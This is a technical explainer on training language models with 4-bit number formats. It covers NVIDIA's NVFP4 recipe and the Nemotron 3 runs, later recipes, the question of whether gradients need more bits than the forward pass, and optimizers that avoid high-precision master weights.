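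**Random Hadamard transforms.** A Hadamard transform replaces a group of numbers with sums and differences of those numbers, which spreads an outlier over the whole group. If one of 16 numbers is 8 and the others are 0, the transform returns 16 numbers of size 2. Applied to both inputs of a product, it leaves the exact result unchanged:

(AH)(HᵀB) = AB

because HHᵀ is the identity matrix. The reverse can also happen, and 16 twos would become a single 8. To make such cases unlikely, NVIDIA first flips some of the signs in a random pattern that stays fixed throughout training.

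NVIDIA transforms only the inputs to the weight-gradient product, XᵀG, where the 16 numbers come from 16 different tokens. Transforming the weights would again make the forward and backward passes use different versions of the same weights. In the 1.2-billion-weight model, applying the transform to either of the other two products increased the loss.

**Stochastic rounding of gradients.** NVIDIA rounds gradients stochastically and rounds weights and activations to the nearest value. In its tests on the 1.2-billion-weight model, training was stable with stochastic rounding of the gradients but diverged when the activations or the weights were rounded stochastically.

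This is consistent with the results for BF16 weights in the previous section, where stochastic rounding acted on the stored weight and lost updates could add up. The 4-bit copies last for only one step and accumulate no updates, so stochastic rounding only makes them less accurate. For instance, the weight of 0.02 is 0.69 in units of its block scale. Rounding it to 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.036, while stochastic rounding gives 0.059 on average. A network can probably also adapt more easily to a rounding error that stays the same from step to step than to one that keeps changing. Gradients are different because the master weights accumulate them over the whole run, along with any rounding bias.

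NVIDIA kept some linear layers in BF16 because training diverged when all of them ran in FP4. The last few layers caused the divergence, and their weight gradients tend to have the largest rounding errors. In its largest test, on a model with 12 billion weights, NVIDIA kept the first two and the last eight of the 62 blocks of layers in BF16, which is 16% of the linear layers. Training also stayed stable with only the last four blocks in BF16, so this was more than necessary.

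NVIDIA also took the 12-billion-weight model after 3.43 trillion tokens and continued training it with one measure removed at a time. Each removal made the loss worse. Such effects may not show up in small models. Random sign flips, for example, made no noticeable difference at 1.2 billion weights but helped at 12 billion.

### Ten trillion tokens in 4 bits

NVIDIA trained the 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens with this recipe and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 loss for most of training. It ended slightly more than 1.5% above it, after the learning rate had fallen. The finished models were close on most tests of knowledge and skill:

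| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| MMLU (an easier version) | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

Each format was run only once, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Programming is the most likely exception because the 4-bit model did worse on both tests, though NVIDIA suspects noise there too. The baseline was itself trained in low precision, so the comparison leaves out any performance already lost to FP8.

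Much of the loss gap is reversible. When NVIDIA switched the matrix products from 4 bits to BF16 after 8.2 trillion tokens, for the last 18% of training, the loss matched the FP8 baseline.

The run tested numerical accuracy, not speed. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA's earlier NVFP4 work simulated the format by rounding the inputs to 4 bits and then multiplying them in BF16.

### The precision of each part

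| Part of training | DeepSeek-V3 | NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the forward product | FP8 | NVFP4; BF16 in 16% of linear layers |
| Inputs to the two backward products | FP8 | NVFP4; BF16 in 16% of linear layers |
| Sums inside the products | about 14 bits, moved to FP32 every 128 terms | FP32 |
| Outputs of the products | BF16 or FP32 | BF16 or FP32 |
| Attention calculation, normalisation, token table, output layer | BF16 or FP32 | BF16 or FP32 |
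| Accumulated weight gradients | FP32 | FP32 |
| Optimizer state | BF16 | FP32 |
| Master weights | FP32 | FP32 |

In one step of NVFP4 training, the computer rounds a copy of an FP32 master weight of 0.02 to 4 bits and uses the result, 0.0145, in the forward product. In the backward pass, it stochastically rounds the incoming gradient to 4 bits, then multiplies it by the same 0.0145 to get the activation gradient and by the 4-bit activations to get the weight gradient. The remaining steps use 32-bit numbers. The computer adds the weight gradient to those from the rest of the batch, updates Adam's two averages and changes the master weight, say to 0.02001.

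At the next step, the 4-bit copy is 0.0145 again. If the block scale doesn't change, the copy stays there until the master weight passes 0.0218, which takes about 176 more updates of 0.00001. The copy then doubles to 0.0290. In the earlier BF16 example, the copy changed after seven updates.

"4-bit training" refers to the precision of the inputs to most of the matrix products. The stored learning state takes 128 bits per weight: 32 for the master copy, 32 for the accumulated gradient and 64 for Adam's two averages. The copy of each weight used in the products takes about 4.5 bits.

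### Nemotron 3

NVIDIA has since trained two much larger models this way, using the chips' actual 4-bit multipliers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights trained on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion weights trained on 20 trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use about a tenth of their weights for each token.

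In Super, the last 15% of the network stayed in BF16, as did the token table, the linear layers around attention, and some extra layers that predict tokens further ahead. Most of the model's other layers either contain the experts or are Mamba layers, a more efficient alternative to attention. The output projections of the Mamba layers ran in 8 bits, because in a smaller model NVFP4 had turned up to 40% of their values into zeros. Ultra kept the same kinds of layers in higher precision.

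Ultra could learn with 4-bit inputs to most of its matrix products, but training became unstable with a 16-bit running total for the gradients of its output layer. NVIDIA had reduced the precision of this total from FP32 to BF16 to speed up communication between chips. At around 8 trillion tokens, the loss began to rise. The extra prediction layers share that output layer, and each contributes to its gradient with a weight of only 0.05. NVIDIA concluded that in BF16 these small contributions were essentially lost when added to the much larger total. Consistent with this explanation, the loss of one of the extra layers had started to spike first. NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint and returned to FP32 accumulation, and training became stable again.

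A second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens, remains unexplained. Switching everything to BF16 did not stop it, so 4-bit products were probably not the immediate cause, though they may have helped make the model unstable. Lowering the learning rate earlier prevented it, and NVIDIA shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

How much 4-bit training raised the loss of these models is harder to measure, because the comparisons come from smaller models and short branches. NVIDIA compared 4-bit training with full BF16 runs and found a loss gap of less than 1% for a model using 3 billion weights per token and less than 0.6% for one using 8 billion. For Ultra, it branched from the main run at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued each branch in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The average gap was below 0.4%. This may be an underestimate, since a model trained in BF16 from the beginning could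 have reached an even lower loss.

By the end of training, 7% of Super's weights had a gradient of exactly zero. In a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 after a trillion tokens. NVIDIA traced many of them to the square weight blocks, where small weights next to large ones round to zero and pass no gradient back. The harm may be slight, because these gradients were tiny in BF16 too, and the number of zero gradients returned to normal after a switch back to BF16. NVIDIA also tried moving Super to 8 bits shortly before the learning rate fell. This improved the loss but not the test scores, so NVIDIA finished the run in NVFP4.

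### Recipes from late 2026

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several recipes on models with 8 billion and 30 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The best combination, called Mosaic, changes three choices in NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. It gives up square weight blocks for finer scales, applies Hadamard transforms to both backward products, and replaces stochastic rounding of the gradients with another unbiased method that adds less noise. It also tries two scales for many of the blocks and keeps the better one. The final loss was less than 1.2% above BF16 for the smaller model and less than 0.81% above it for the larger one. With NVIDIA's recipe, these gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger.

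Mosaic still needed some high-precision layers. With every layer in NVFP4, the 8-billion-weight model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the recipes took more than 150 billion tokens to settle, and the weaker ones often looked better at first, so short experiments can be misleading about which 4-bit recipe is best.

This matters for the recipe in *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, which uses FP4 in all 112 internal linear layers and drops the Hadamard transforms. Block scales are never negative, so the recipe uses E4M3's sign bit to extend their range. An 8-billion-weight model trained this way was stable for 189 billion tokens and finished with a loss 1.9% above BF16's. NVIDIA's recipe finished 3.6% above BF16 in the same study, but it did much better in NVIDIA's own test of a model this size, and the run in this study had restarted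 halfway with its data order reset. The new recipe looks promising, but its run ended well before the point where Mosaic diverged without BF16 layers. Current chips also can't use the new scales directly, so training relied on software emulation.

A longer run suggests the model's design matters too. In *Dory1.0-4B*, Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens without exempting the first or last layers. The model repeatedly rescales its activations to a fixed length, which may limit the outliers that make FP4 difficult, although the run did not test this explanation. The master weights, Adam's averages and the accumulated gradients stayed in FP32 throughout the 4-bit phase. They then trained the model in BF16 for 1.5 trillion tokens while the learning rate fell.

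### Speed in practice

Real training speeds up much less than peak speeds would suggest. Dory's 4-bit phase ran only about 20% faster than BF16. Matrix products are only part of each step, so if they take 60% of the time and become four times as fast, the whole step becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Low precision also adds work, because the computer must find the largest value in each block, calculate the scales, round the numbers and arrange them separately for the forward and backward products.

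In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) reduced this overhead by combining many of these steps, and measured speed and loss for an 8-billion-weight model trained on up to 160 billion tokens. The NVFP4 rows below use NVIDIA's own software.

| Recipe | Tokens per second per chip | Final loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | – |
| NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 27,100 | 0.87% |
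| NVFP4 in all blocks | 27,600 | 1.34% |
| MXFP4 with combined steps | 37,200 | 2.11% |

The MXFP4 version is twice as fast as BF16 and 37% faster than the most accurate 4-bit version, but its loss is 1.24 percentage points higher than that version's. In NVIDIA's comparison of formats, closing a one-point gap took 36% more tokens. If the same were true here, the extra training would cancel the MXFP4 version's speed advantage over the more accurate one. This is only a rough estimate, because the 36% figure comes from a longer run of a different model. The test scores in Hu's experiments also did not follow the order of the losses.

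Inference gains more from 4 bits than training does. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the larger model produced 2.43 times as much output in NVFP4 as in BF16 on a test workload. It kept a median of 99.62% of its BF16 accuracy across 36 benchmarks.

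## Whether the backward pass needs more bits than the forward pass

Researchers have long held that gradients need more bits than weights and activations. This claim could be about the backward products, GWᵀ and XᵀG, whose rounded inputs are used for only one step, or about the weight update, which needs high-precision storage or careful rounding so that small changes can add up. The update's need for precision doesn't mean that the inputs to the backward products need more bits, and in some recent experiments those inputs tolerated 4 bits better than the inputs to the forward product did.

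### Early work with few-bit gradients

By 2016, some image classifiers ran their forward pass on 1-bit weights and activations but still used 32-bit gradients in training. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *DoReFa-Net*, reduced the gradients as well. They tried many combinations on photographs of house numbers. With 1-bit weights and 2-bit activations, their largest network gave these results:

| Bits per gradient | Accuracy |
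|---|---|
| 2 | 90.9% |
| 3 | 96.8% |
| 4 | 97.5% |
| 8 | 97.5% |
| 32 | 97.6% |

The same network with 32 bits throughout reached 97.5%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that gradients are the most sensitive to precision, followed by activations and then weights. On ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 kinds of object, 4-bit gradients clearly hurt accuracy, so they used 6-bit gradients.

On ImageNet, the 32-bit network scored 55.9%. Reducing the weights to 1 bit and the activations to 2 bits, while keeping 32-bit gradients, lowered accuracy to 47.7%. Reducing the gradients to 6 bits as well lowered it to 46.1%. The reductions in the forward pass account for 8.2 of the 9.8 points lost, but the forward pass was also cut to far fewer bits.

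Gradients needed as many bits as they did partly because of the number format. Zhou and colleagues used evenly spaced values with one scale factor per training example, so the largest gradient in a layer set the scale for all of that example's gradients in the layer. Gradients vary a lot in size, so some of the bits were needed to cover that range. DeepSeek's FP8 training is consistent with this, since having each scale factor cover fewer values let it use E4M3 for gradients instead of the wider-ranging E5M2.

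Zhou and colleagues could round weights and activations deterministically, but they had to round gradients stochastically, by adding a random offset of up to half a step before rounding. They added the resulting updates to unrounded weights.

*Scalable Methods for 8-bit Training of Neural Networks* (2018) describes a method that computes activation gradients from 8-bit numbers but keeps the weight-gradient product in full precision, which proved crucial for accuracy. The choice was also partly practical, because no other layer depends on the weight gradients, so computing them more slowly does little to delay the backward pass. *Adaptive Precision Training* (2019) describes a line of research that used 1 to 8 bits in the forward pass but 32 bits for both backward products.

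NVIDIA's NVFP4 recipe uses 4-bit inputs in all three matrix products for most layers, so the backward pass does not always need a wider format than the forward pass. As formats narrow, though, the backward pass may still be the first to have too little precision.

### When rounding noise overwhelms the gradient

Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues (2025), in *FP4 All the Way*, trained a 7-billion-weight language model with 4-bit inputs to all three products and worked out when 4-bit gradients become too noisy. Let g be the exact gradient for d weights. Stochastic rounding adds noise that averages to zero and has standard deviation σ in each component. For a small step with learning rate η, the expected change in the loss is

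E[ΔL] = −η‖g‖² + (η²/2)(gᵀHg + σ² tr H)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves, and tr H is the sum of its diagonal entries. The first term is the decrease in loss from moving downhill, and the second is the increase from overshooting, which noise makes larger.

Chmiel and colleagues assume that the curvature along the gradient is close to the average curvature, h. Then gᵀHg = h‖g‖² and tr H = hd, so

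E[ΔL] = −η‖g‖² + (η²h/2)(‖g‖² + dσ²)

The best learning rate for this step is ‖g‖² / [h(‖g‖² + dσ²)]. Substituting it gives an expected drop in the loss of

(‖g‖² / 2h) × 1/(1 + x²), where x = σ√d / ‖g‖

The first factor is the drop without any noise, and x is the typical length of the noise relative to the gradient. As x grows, the second factor falls from 1 towards 0. Chmiel and colleagues put their threshold where it falls fastest. Its slope is −2x/(1 + x²)², which is steepest when 1 + x² = 4x², or x = 1/√3. This corresponds to

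‖g‖ = √3 σ√d

By the same formula, a step at the threshold still makes three quarters of the progress it would make without noise, provided the learning rate is the best one for that amount of noise. In practice nobody retunes the learning rate at every step, so the last column below shows the progress when it stays at 1/h, the best value without noise. That progress is proportional to 1 − x².

| Noise relative to the threshold | ‖g‖ / (σ√d) | Progress, best learning rate | Progress, learning rate 1/h |
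|---|---|---|---|
| half | 3.46 | 92% | 92% |
| equal | 1.73 | 75% | 67% |
| double | 0.87 | 43% | −33% (the loss rises) |

Chmiel and colleagues simulated training on a simple quadratic loss at three noise levels. At half the threshold noise, the loss closely followed the noise-free run. At the threshold it fell more slowly, and at double the threshold it stopped falling. With the best learning rate it would have kept falling, which suggests that the simulation used a rate too high for that much noise.

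They also trained a 60-million-weight Llama model, a common language-model design, and switched to higher-precision gradients at step 1,000. This raised the ratio of gradient to noise above √3, and the model's loss immediately matched that of the full-precision run. The result supports the idea that gradient noise had been raising the loss. It is weaker evidence for √3 as the threshold, because one switch can't show whether a somewhat lower ratio would have worked as well.

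Block scaling gives smaller gradients smaller scales, and therefore smaller rounding errors, but this may not prevent the problem. The rounding errors depend on the gradients of individual tokens, which increasingly cancel in the sum over the batch as the model improves. The total gradient can therefore shrink much faster than the rounding noise. The derivation leaves out the noise from random batches. If that noise is much larger than the rounding noise, extra bits will help little.

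Chmiel and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model on its last 20 billion tokens with the backward pass in BF16 and the forward pass still in 4 bits. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 6.50 before this phase, after 200 billion tokens, compared with 6.29 for a BF16 model. Afterwards it was 6.24, compared with 6.21 for the BF16 model at the same number of tokens. They also restarted the learning rate schedule for this phase, which may explain some of the improvement.

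### Bias does more damage than noise

The derivation assumes that the rounding errors average to zero. Suppose instead that each gradient has an average error μ, and take a single weight whose loss curves upwards with strength h. The weight settles where the true gradient cancels the error, at a distance μ/h from its best value. Random noise with standard deviation σ makes the weight hover around the best value instead, with the variance ησ²/(2h) given earlier for exact weights. The loss left over in each case is

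bias: μ² / (2h)

noise: η σ² / 4

Lowering the learning rate reduces the loss caused by gradient noise but not the loss caused by gradient bias. With curvature h = 1, noise standard deviation σ = 0.1, bias μ = 0.01 and learning rate η = 0.001, the bias is a tenth as large as the noise but causes 20 times as much loss.

Rounding rules therefore differ between the forward and backward passes. In a model with 350 million weights, Chmiel and colleagues applied stochastic rounding to one of the six product inputs at a time and rounded the others to the nearest value. Stochastic rounding lowered the loss when applied to the gradients in either backward product or to the activations in the weight-gradient product. It raised the loss when applied to either forward input or to the weights in the backward pass, in line with NVIDIA's tests.

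### Rounding one pass at a time

Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, measured the effect of quantizing each pass. They trained a 430-million-weight language model on 12.8 billion tokens with the forward products, the backward products or both in NVFP4. The forward pass used either square weight blocks, as in NVIDIA's recipe, or a separate scale for every 16 weights, with the better of two candidate scales for each block. The backward pass used one of three unbiased methods: plain stochastic rounding, random Hadamard transforms followed by stochastic rounding, or MS-EDEN, which keeps the error close to that of round-to-nearest.

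| Forward pass | Backward pass | Loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | plain stochastic rounding | 0.72% |
| BF16 | Hadamard, then stochastic rounding | 0.32% |
| BF16 | MS-EDEN | 0.36% |
| 4-bit, square blocks | BF16 | 1.22% |
| 4-bit, blocks of 16 | BF16 | 0.94% |
| 4-bit, blocks of 16 | plain stochastic rounding | 1.42% |
| 4-bit, blocks of 16 | MS-EDEN | 1.07% |

Even the best method for quantizing the forward pass degraded results more than the worst method for quantizing the backward pass, although the backward pass contains two of the three matrix products. Once the forward pass was in 4 bits, moving the backward pass to 4 bits with MS-EDEN added only 0.13 percentage points to the degradation.

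These results are slightly at odds with those for the 7-billion-weight model, which nearly caught up with BF16 while its forward pass was still in 4 bits. The restarted learning rate schedule might explain the difference, as might the model's larger size, since forward rounding may harm larger models less.

### Unbiased rounding with less noise

MS-EDEN comes from Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026), in *Quartet II*, who wanted gradients that are unbiased without the large errors of stochastic rounding. It works in four steps:

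1. Apply a randomised Hadamard transform to each group of 128 numbers. This rotates the group, treated as a vector, in a random way.
2. Round the results to NVFP4 with round-to-nearest.
3. For each block of 16, compute a correction factor S = ⟨x, x⟩ / ⟨x, Q(x)⟩, where x is the rotated block, Q(x) is the rounded block, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.
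4. Multiply the block's scale by S and round the new scale stochastically.

The correction makes the rounded block's component along the original block equal to the original. The remaining error is perpendicular to the original. Because the rotation is random, this error points in a different direction each time and averages out.

The five weights that NVFP4 turned into 0.1741, 0.1161, −0.0435, 0.0145 and 0 in the previous section can serve as example gradients, leaving out the rotation. The two sums are 0.0439 and 0.0448, so S is 0.98, and the block scale of 26 should be corrected to 25.5. The nearest values that E4M3 can hold are 24 and 26, so the method picks 26 with a probability of about 74% and 24 otherwise. It makes this random choice once per block instead of once for each of the 16 elements.

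Panferov and colleagues compared the mean squared errors on normally distributed numbers with a variance of 1:

| Method | Mean squared error | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 0.0090 | no |
| Stochastic rounding | 0.0235 | yes |
| MS-EDEN | 0.0094 | yes |

MS-EDEN is therefore unbiased and loses almost no accuracy, but the computer must rotate and round the weights and activations again for the backward pass. The complete recipe, Quartet II, combines MS-EDEN with the blocks of 16 and the choice of two scales in the forward pass. In language models of up to 1.9 billion weights, Quartet II cut the loss gap to BF16 by 15–25% compared with earlier NVFP4 recipes.

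Kim and colleagues traced most of this gain to the forward pass. Replacing Quartet II's MS-EDEN with a Hadamard transform and stochastic rounding raised the loss by only 0.07 percentage points. Also switching to square weight blocks raised it by another 0.27 points. MS-EDEN has less than half the squared error of stochastic rounding, so it should have made a larger difference if backward noise had been the main limit on this model.

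### A law for the cost of each pass

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to 375 training runs with models of 280 to 910 million weights. Scaling laws of this type predict the loss L from the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D. Theirs is

L = [A(ρ_N N)^−α + B(ρ_D D)^−β]^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

A, B, α, β, γ and E are fitted to BF16 runs, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited data and weights. Rounding enters the formula through the other four quantities.

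The factor ρ_N describes how forward rounding makes a network behave like a smaller one, because coarse weights can represent fewer functions. The factor ρ_D describes how backward rounding makes the data count for less, because noisy gradients need more steps to make the same progress. More weights or more data can make up for these two effects. The persistent errors ε_f (forward) and ε_b (backward) stay the same however large the model or the data set. The table gives the values from the fit to the three smaller model sizes:

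| Quantity | 8 bits (MXFP8) | 4 bits (NVFP4) |
|---|---|---|
| ρ_N, effective share of the weights | 0.987 | 0.922 |
| ρ_D, effective share of the data | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| ε_f | 0.0021 | 0.0151 |
| ε_b, MS-EDEN or Hadamard with stochastic rounding | – | 0.0076 |
| ε_b, plain stochastic rounding | – | 0.0215 |
| ε_b, 8-bit rounding | 0.0004 | – |

For the 430-million-weight model with a 4-bit forward pass, these values give an increase of about 0.013 from the smaller effective size and 0.015 from persistent error. The total of 0.028 is close to the measured increase of 0.030.

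Kim and colleagues illustrate how rounding in the forward pass can cause a permanent error. Suppose the loss is (w − 1/4)² and the forward pass rounds the stored weight w to a whole number. If w is just above 1/2, the forward pass uses 1, where the gradient is 1.5. The update moves w down by 1.5η, to just below 1/2. The forward pass then uses 0, where the gradient is −0.5, so w moves up by 0.5η at each step and takes three steps to get back. This cycle repeats forever, so the forward pass uses 1 a quarter of the time and the average loss is 3/16. Keeping the weight at 0 would give a loss of 1/16. Neither a lower learning rate nor a more precise stored weight helps, because the gradient is always computed at the rounded weight.

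The evidence for the persistent backward error, ε_b, is weaker. In the theory, it comes from biased gradients, but the largest fitted value is for plain stochastic rounding, which is unbiased. The term probably also includes noise that did not average out within these runs. When Kim and colleagues removed ε_b from the law, its prediction error on new runs rose by only 9%, whereas removing ε_f tripled it.

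An earlier law, from the first version of Quartet, had the same two effective shares but no persistent errors, so under that law more training could compensate for any loss from rounding. When a law includes persistent errors, low precision becomes less attractive as the budget grows, because those errors don't shrink as the other parts of the loss do. Kim and colleagues compared 4-bit products that run three times as fast as BF16 with 8-bit products that run 1.8 times as fast as BF16. In their calculation, 8 bits become the better choice for the forward pass at about 10^20 FLOP, and for both passes at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

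They therefore advise lowering the precision of the backward pass first. It contains two thirds of the arithmetic, so moving a layer to 4 bits saves more computation there than in the forward pass. The persistent error is also about half as large. Protecting the most sensitive layers works better in the backward pass too. When they kept the first and last layers (half the network in total) in 8 bits, the backward pass had 33% of the degradation it had with every layer in 4 bits, compared with 47% for the forward pass.

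The second of these reasons depends on a good rounding method. With plain stochastic rounding, the persistent error is larger in the backward pass than in the forward pass, so in a big enough model, rounding the backward pass would do more harm. The budget figures also extrapolate far beyond the runs used to fit the law, the largest of which used less than 2 × 10^20 FLOP. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, trained mostly in 4 bits, used roughly 7 × 10^24. Ultra shows that 4-bit training is possible at that scale, but not whether 8-bit training would have used the same budget better.

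### Final weights and averaged weights

Wang and Mahoney studied the same choice in a model simple enough for proofs, and found that the answer depends on which weights one keeps at the end of training. In their network, a fixed random layer turns each input into M features, and training adjusts only the weights v that combine those features into a prediction. With features z and target y, the exact update for one example is

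v ← v − η z(zᵀv − y)

The features appear twice. The forward pass uses them to make the prediction zᵀv, and the backward pass multiplies them by the prediction error to get the gradient. Wang and Mahoney round the two copies separately and stochastically, giving

v ← v − η b(aᵀv − y)

where a is the forward copy and b the backward copy. Everything else is exact, including the weights and the prediction error. "Backward precision" here therefore means the precision of the activations in the weight-gradient product. The network has only one trained layer, so it never has to send a gradient back to an earlier one.

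An error in the forward copy changes the prediction, which makes the update along that example's features too large or too small. Later examples soon correct this, because features vary mostly along a few strong directions. An error in the backward copy moves the weights in directions that have little to do with the data, including many in which the features hardly vary. Later examples barely correct errors in those directions, so they fade slowly.

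In a wide network, forward rounding does more harm than backward rounding if the final weights are used. Forward noise grows as the weights grow during training, and the most recent errors have had no time to fade. Averaging the weights over the whole run removes most of this noise, because each forward error affects only a short stretch of the run. Averaging helps much less with backward errors, because each one persists in many of the weights being averaged. For long runs with noisy targets, Wang and Mahoney prove that the ratio of forward to backward damage grows with network width for the final weights and shrinks with width for the averaged weights.

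In a simulation that divided five mantissa bits between the forward and backward copies, the best split was 4 forward and 1 backward for the final weights, but 2 forward and 3 backward for the averaged weights. Extra bits help the final weights most late in training, when there is little time left to correct an error. Extra backward bits help the averaged weights most early in training, because an early error enters more of the average.

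For averaged weights, Wang and Mahoney also derived how fast the prediction error falls as the compute budget F grows, with the best width and training time for each budget. The error is proportional to F raised to a negative power, whose size depends on two constants, a and b. The constant a measures how quickly the variance of the inputs falls from the strongest direction to weaker ones, and b measures the same decline for the part of the target that each direction explains. Their simulations used a = 2 and b = 1.5.

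| Rounded copies | Power of F | With a = 2, b = 1.5 | Reduction in error from 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −(b − 1)/(a + 1) | −1/6 | 3.2-fold |
| forward only | −(b − 1)/(a + 1) | −1/6 | 3.2-fold |
| backward only | −(b − 1)/(a + b) | −1/7 | 2.7-fold |
| both | −(b − 1)/(2a) | −1/8 | 2.4-fold |

Rounding the backward copy slows the rate of improvement, but rounding the forward copy doesn't. This rate alone doesn't determine which precision is better at a given budget, because coarse arithmetic uses less of the budget. At one budget in the simulations, rounding both copies to a single mantissa bit gave a 9.7% lower error than exact arithmetic, because the savings allowed a wider network and longer training.

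Developers of language models usually keep the final weights. For these, the theory favours more bits in the forward pass, which agrees with the experiments by Kim and colleagues. But lowering the learning rate at the end of a run also averages out some noise, so real training probably lies between the two cases.

### How a 16-bit forward pass can ruin a 32-bit backward pass

The number of bits in the backward pass can matter little. For more than two years, users reported that small GPT-2 language models sometimes trained normally for several thousand steps before their loss exploded. This happened in BF16 with flash attention, a memory-saving way to compute attention. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure with a BF16 forward pass and an FP32 backward pass, and traced it to a rounding bias.

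For each token, attention computes a weighted sum of vectors from other tokens. Flash attention first scales the weights so that the largest is exactly 1. If several tokens tie for the largest weight, their vectors all enter the sum at full size. In the network that failed, some components of these vectors were mostly negative. Adding two such numbers often gave a result one bit too long for BF16, and the small terms already in the sum tended to make it round away from zero. In one case, the exact result was −4.704 and BF16 stored −4.719.

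The backward pass reuses this stored output to compute a correction for each token. An error in the correction adds an unwanted matrix, scaled by the error, to the gradient of some of the attention weights. Qiu and Yao found that these matrices were similar across tokens and training steps and that the errors were mostly positive, so the unwanted updates added up instead of cancelling. The weights grew abnormally large, and the loss exploded.

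Computing the attention output in FP32, with everything else unchanged, made training stable. A small change that kept all the weights in the sum below 1 and removed the bias also made training stable, with the output still in BF16. A model with that change trained stably for 600,000 steps.

The error in that one addition was about 0.3%. The mean squared error of 0.0235 above implies that plain stochastic rounding to NVFP4 typically changes a number by about 15% of the numbers' typical size, yet models can train on gradients rounded that way.

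Unbiased rounding is not always enough either. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm*, studied a similar failure in 390-million-weight models with 8-bit attention. They rounded the attention output stochastically in the forward pass, then computed the correction in the backward pass with either the same rounded output or a new stochastic rounding of the original. Although the two copies had the same number of bits and the same average accuracy, training failed with the reused copy and succeeded with the new one in all three pairs of runs. In the first pair, the final loss was 7.31 with the reused copy and 3.26 with the new one.

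The correction multiplies the stored output by the gradient from later layers. This gradient depends on the rounding error in the forward pass, because the later layers processed the rounded output. If the backward pass reuses that output, both factors depend on the same rounding error, and the error in their product need not average to zero. If the output is rounded separately for the backward pass, the new rounding error is independent of the gradient, so it averages out.

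Reusing the forward pass's rounded activations in the backward pass is sometimes better than rounding them again. If a layer multiplied its weights by rounded activations, the weight gradient of that computation depends on those same rounded activations. This fits a result from Wang and Mahoney's tests on a small language model and an image classifier. With one mantissa bit, the loss was lower when the forward and weight-gradient products shared one rounded copy of the activations than when each had its own.

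### Which errors average out

Most of these results depend more on whether rounding errors cancel over time than on the number of bits. A rounding error in the backward pass affects one update, and the next step brings a new error. If these errors are unbiased and unrelated to the numbers they multiply, they largely cancel as the updates add up over training. In the forward pass, the error in a weight can stay much the same for hundreds of steps, until the weight's 4-bit copy changes. It also remains after training if the finished network runs in 4 bits. This is probably why 4-bit rounding did more harm in the forward pass than in the backward pass in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

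The precision of the backward pass becomes the limiting factor when this cancellation fails or is too slow. That can happen near the end of training, when the gradient is small compared with the noise, or when the errors are biased, as in flash attention. It can also happen when averaging the weights has removed most of the forward noise, so that backward errors make up the larger part. Extra bits help in all these cases, but removing a bias or using finer scales may take fewer resources.

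The cancellation takes place in the stored weights, and these results depend on storing them precisely. Zhou and colleagues added 6-bit gradients to unrounded weights, Kim and colleagues updated full-precision weights, and Wang and Mahoney assume exact weights in their theory.

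## Training without a high-precision copy of the weights

An FP32 master copy takes about seven times as much memory as the 4-bit copy used in the matrix products. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few experts, but the master weights of all of them stay in memory. Developers have tried several ways to remove the master copy. Small updates still have to add up somehow, so removing the master copy may only move the extra bits to another part of training.

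### Storing master weights in fewer bits

Peng, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft (*FP8-LM*, 2023) tested which stored numbers can be kept at lower precision while training a GPT model with 125 million weights. FP8 master weights raised the loss. FP16 master weights with a scale factor for each matrix did as well as FP32, while BF16, which has three fewer mantissa bits than FP16, did slightly worse. Adam's running average of the gradient (the momentum) worked in FP8. Storing its running average of the squared gradient in FP8 made training diverge, probably because squaring small gradients produced values too small for FP8 to represent.

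The final recipe used 16 bits for the master weight, 8 for the gradient, 8 for the momentum and 16 for the average squared gradient, a total of 48 bits per weight instead of 128. In models with 7 to 175 billion weights, the loss stayed very close to that of ordinary BF16 training, though the largest model was trained on only 40 billion tokens.

*ECO* (Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as showing that FP8 accumulation fails in large language models. The cited experiment showed only that one small model's loss got worse, without diverging.

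### How ECO works

ECO, the Error-Compensating Optimizer, stores the weights only in low precision and uses error feedback, which saves the part of an update lost to rounding and adds it to later updates. Error feedback was developed for distributed training, where chips compress the gradients they exchange. It normally needs an extra number for each weight to hold the error, but ECO instead adds the error to the momentum, which most optimizers already store.

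For a weight w with gradient g, momentum m, learning rate η and momentum decay β, one step is

1. m ← βm + (1 − β)g
2. w′ = w − ηm, in high precision
3. w ← Q(w′), the rounded weight, which replaces the old one
4. e = w′ − w, the rounding error
5. m ← m + (1/η)(1 − 1/β)e

The factor in front of e is negative because β is less than 1. The weight moves in the opposite direction to m, so a lost increase makes the next increase larger.

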